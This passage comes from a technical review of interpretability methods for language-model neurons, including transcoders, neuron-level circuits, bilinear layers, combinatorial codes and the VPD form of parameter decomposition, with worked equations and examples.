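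| Removed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 63 closely matched features | 75.2% |
| The other 24 features | No noticeable change |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |

The drop to 30.6% is close to the effect of removing the neurons, so the transcoder captures most of the mechanism. Shabalin and Piotrowski attribute the drop to neuron features and regard the other 24 as artefacts of incomplete training. But removing those 24 along with the rest lowered the figure by another 45 points, so they can't be irrelevant.

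They may affect accuracy only in combination, because each answer counts as either right or wrong. Suppose the correct answer leads the runner-up by 10 logits, and removing the 63 features reduces that lead by 8 while removing the 24 reduces it by 3. The correct answer would stay ahead if either set were removed, but fall behind if both were. The poorly matched features would then carry a real part of the neurons' contribution, spread over directions that don't match any one neuron.

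### Starting from a task or from the activations

SNMF would probably not have put these 28 neurons in one group, because it groups neurons that fire together and the two parity neurons never fire on the same sum. Given enough sums, it might find one feature for odd sums and another for even sums, or one for each final digit. Each feature would then contain only part of the mechanism. Feucht and colleagues could treat the neurons as one unit because they grouped them by where the neurons write their output.

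Their approach needs a task with known answers and a hypothesis about the intermediate steps. It covers only one behaviour at a time and finds only what the researcher has thought to look for, while SNMF can produce groups that nobody expected. DAS adds the risk that a trained subspace will produce the desired answer in a way the model doesn't normally use. Feucht and colleagues reduced this risk by locating the circles with probes trained only on addition, then using those circles to steer answers about months, weekdays and hours. The steering worked, but they had to amplify the circles tenfold.

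### Circuits made of neurons

Arora and colleagues also start from a task, but they search the whole model and don't need a hypothesis about the intermediate steps. Their main test was subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. They used pairs of sentence openings, one with a plural subject and one with a singular subject, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured the model's preference for "are" over "is". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to find the circuit and 40 to test it.

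Their method gives each neuron a score for how much it contributes to the preference:

$$\text{score} = \Delta a \cdot \frac{\partial m}{\partial a},$$

where $\Delta a$ is the difference in the neuron's activation between the two sentences and $m$ is the difference between the two verbs' logits. Ordinary gradients can be misleading in a deep network, so they calculate this one with attention patterns, gates and normalisation frozen at their current values. The neurons with the highest scores form the circuit.

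To test a circuit $C$, they set every other neuron to its average activation and compare the result with the full model $M$ and with a model in which all the neurons are at their averages ($\varnothing$):

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

If the logit difference in favour of "are" is 4 for the full model, 0 for the averaged model and 3.6 for the circuit alone, faithfulness is 0.9. A second measure, completeness, uses the same formula but with the circuit's neurons set to their averages and the rest unchanged. A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness and 0 on completeness.

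About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both, which is about as sparse as circuits made of SAE features. SAEs did better in earlier comparisons partly because those comparisons used the coordinates of the MLP layer's output as "neurons". Those coordinates are not a privileged basis, and circuits built from them were about 100 times larger than circuits built from activations. The rest of the gap came from an older scoring method.

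inneratom-ai found that a single token can need hundreds of thousands of neurons, far more than the two hundred in the subject–verb agreement circuit, but it used a stricter test. It required the model to preserve its predictions in general, whereas the circuit has to preserve only the choice between two verb forms. Setting neurons to their averages also disrupts the model less than setting them to zero. If all the sentences follow one template, the averages still contain what the sentences have in common, such as the fact that a verb should come next.

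Arora and colleagues then traced questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" They found 257 important neurons for this question, chose 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, and sorted those into six groups, including "Texas", "capital" and "say Austin". Changing the strength of a group changed the model's top answer in the expected way for every group except "state". For example, suppressing "Texas" made the model name other states' capitals. In most of 50 such questions, changing just one neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model name the state instead of its capital.

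These groups have a clearer role in a computation than SNMF groups do, and they can span layers. The "Texas" group has one neuron in layer 6 and another in layer 21, and SNMF cannot combine them when it factorises each layer separately. But Arora and colleagues formed the groups by hand from written descriptions and left out most of the circuit. The steering results show that the 23 neurons matter but do not show that they are sufficient.

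The connections between neurons are even harder to interpret. Keeping about 100,000 of them preserved just over 80% of the verb preference. Arora and colleagues say a main limitation is that they lack a principled way to cluster neurons, though they report that a later automated pipeline solves much of this problem. SNMF could supply candidate clusters, but neurons that play the same role in a circuit don't always fire together.

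### Bilinear layers and their eigenvectors

All the methods so far depend on the text that a researcher runs through the model. The weights are the same for every text, so a researcher could in principle use them to predict what a layer would do with untried inputs. The layer's nonlinear function makes this difficult. *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability* (2023) explains that a ReLU layer in effect multiplies each neuron's input by a modifier whose value is unknown until the input has passed through the network.

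Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, avoid the obstacle by changing the architecture. A bilinear layer is a gated layer without the Swish function, so each activation is a simple product:

$$a_j = (w^{\text{gate}}_j \cdot h)(w^{\text{in}}_j \cdot h).$$

Choose any direction $u$ in the layer's output. Neuron $j$ contributes to it with weight $z_j = u \cdot v_j$, so the direction defines a weighted group of neurons. The group's total contribution is

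$$\sum_j z_j a_j = h^\top Q h = \sum_i \lambda_i (q_i \cdot h)^2, \qquad Q = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j z_j\left(w^{\text{gate}}_j w^{\text{in}\top}_j + w^{\text{in}}_j w^{\text{gate}\top}_j\right).$$

The vectors $q_i$ are the eigenvectors of $Q$, and the numbers $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues. Each term squares the input's component along one direction, and the sign of the eigenvalue determines whether the term raises or lowers the output. There are no other interactions, and the formula is exact for every input.

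Take a neuron whose gate reads $x_1$ (court) and whose linear part reads $x_2$ (Korean). Its activation is

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2 - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2.$$

For a Korean court ruling this is $1 - 0 = 1$, and for an English one it is $\tfrac14 - \tfrac14 = 0$. So the weights show that the neuron requires both properties, even if every court text in the sample was Korean.

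Pearce and colleagues tested the method mainly on small image classifiers with one bilinear layer. For handwritten digits, the most important eigenvectors looked like strokes, such as the top bar of a 5. The top eigenvectors from separate training runs had cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9, and keeping only a handful per digit lowered accuracy by 0.01%. In another test, a network had to detect images that resembled either a particular "1" or its negative. The researchers could identify this rule from the weights alone, because one eigenvector had the shape of that "1" and squaring makes the negative count equally.

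The evidence from language models is more limited. Pearce and colleagues found a small circuit that reverses the predicted sentiment after the word "not", but they described its inputs and outputs with SAE features, so their analysis again depends on recorded text. The method also isn't exact for Llama or Gemma, because their gates are nonlinear. The bilinear formula is a fair approximation only when the gate is strongly open. Developers could adopt bilinear language models instead, which perform only slightly worse than SwiGLU models.

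### Sets of neurons as codes

*Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (Adler, Alistarh and Shavit, 2025) gives groups of neurons a more direct role in computation. In feature channel coding, the code of an input feature is the set of neurons to which it has positive weights. Two features the network has to combine share a code. In the paper's example, a layer computes three logical ANDs, including "$x_3$ and $x_6$". The weight columns for $x_3$ and $x_6$ are identical, and the neurons in their shared code compute the AND.

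As an example, suppose a layer has four neurons, every weight is 0 or 1, and each neuron outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(s - 1)$, where $s$ is the sum of its inputs. Let $x_3$ and $x_6$ share the code {1, 2}, and let $x_2$ and $x_4$ share the code {2, 3}.

| Inputs that are on | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_3$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_3$ and $x_6$ | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_3$ and $x_2$ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
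| $x_3$, $x_6$, $x_2$ and $x_4$ | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

Neuron 2 alone is ambiguous, but when neurons 1 and 2 are both active, $x_3$ and $x_6$ are both on. Four neurons form six pairs, so the layer can encode up to six ANDs. In the last row, neurons 1 and 3 are both active, so a later layer would also detect the AND with the code {1, 3}, even if that AND is false. The scheme works only if few features are on at once.

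The weights here show why the neurons belong together, which their activations can't. In a code, two unrelated ANDs can share a neuron because the layer has too few neurons to give each AND its own. Overlap between two groups is therefore not enough to show that their concepts are related, though the large overlap among the seven weekday groups is unlikely to be a coincidence.

So far, the evidence comes from a theoretical construction and from what Shabalin and Piotrowski describe as small Boolean networks, whose inputs are all true or false. The features in those networks are known in advance. In a language model, a researcher would have to find the input features before looking for matching columns, and those features may themselves be directions in the residual stream.

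### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition breaks each weight matrix into many simple parts and looks for parts the model needs on only a few inputs. It doesn't require a special architecture or a list of known features. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the approach easier to scale, but researchers had applied it only to toy models and a single layer of GPT-2 Small. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a complete language model with a version called VPD.

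VPD writes a weight matrix as a sum of rank-one matrices, plus a small remainder $\Delta$:

$$W = \sum_c U_c V_c^\top + \Delta.$$

Each part reads the input $h$ along $V_c$ and writes along $U_c$. In the first matrix of an MLP layer, $U_c$ is a list of weights over the neurons, so each part contains a neuron group and the direction that drives it. The part adds $U_c (V_c \cdot h)$ to the neurons' input. The strength $V_c \cdot h$ comes directly from the model's input and weights, while SNMF has to fit its coefficients afterwards. The neurons' nonlinear function still acts on their total input.

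A second network estimates how important each part is on each token, as a number $g$ between 0 and 1. Training favours low values of $g$, but must also preserve the model's predictions when each part is multiplied by any number from its $g$ to 1. A part must therefore be removable if $g = 0$, and is left unchanged if $g = 1$.

The supposedly unimportant parts have to be removable in any combination. Suppose one part raises a logit by 3 and another lowers it by 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that only removes them together would miss their effects. Removing just one would change the logit by 3. There are too many combinations to try them all, so the 2025 method samples them at random. VPD also searches for the combinations that do the most damage.

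Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose all 24 attention and MLP matrices in a four-layer model with 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Llama-3.1-8B. About 10,000 parts remained in use after training, and each token needed 205 of them on average, which is eight or nine per matrix. They found most of the parts they examined easy to interpret, and they edited some by hand to change how the model predicts emotions. They also found computations that several attention heads carry out together, which no analysis of MLP activations could reveal.

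The parts don't yet reproduce the model accurately. With all of them switched on, the loss was 2.72, compared with 2.71 for the original model, but it rose to between 2.94 and 3.02 when Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the parts that the second network rated as important. The original model had reached that loss after 8% to 12% of its training.

The search for damaging combinations of "unimportant" parts changed the model's predictions by a KL divergence of 0.83 after 20 steps, but by 25 after 160 steps. Some of these combinations are therefore essential. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such a search might not be desirable, but a divergence of 25 means that low importance scores do not guarantee that parts are unimportant in combination.

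VPD lost less accuracy than transcoders for the same model did with the same number of active parts. That advantage disappeared when the transcoders were trained for the same objectives as VPD, although VPD did better on tests that differed from the training objective.

Even a perfect decomposition of the weights might not settle whether a model builds "Monday" from core and exclusive neurons. Suppose the seven days arrive at an MLP layer as perpendicular directions $d_i$. Let $c$ be the list of weights for the core neurons and $e_i$ the list for each day's exclusive neurons. Then

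$$\sum_{i=1}^{7} (c + e_i)\,d_i^\top = c\left(\sum_{i=1}^{7} d_i\right)^{\!\top} + \sum_{i=1}^{7} e_i\,d_i^\top.$$

The left side has one part for each day, each including the core, while the right side has a separate part for the core. Both sides add up to the same weights, so they give the same output on every input. As with absorption in SAEs, a penalty on the number of active parts favours the left side. SNMF also gives each weekday its own copy of the core, so agreement between the two methods would not show that the copies are separate in the model.
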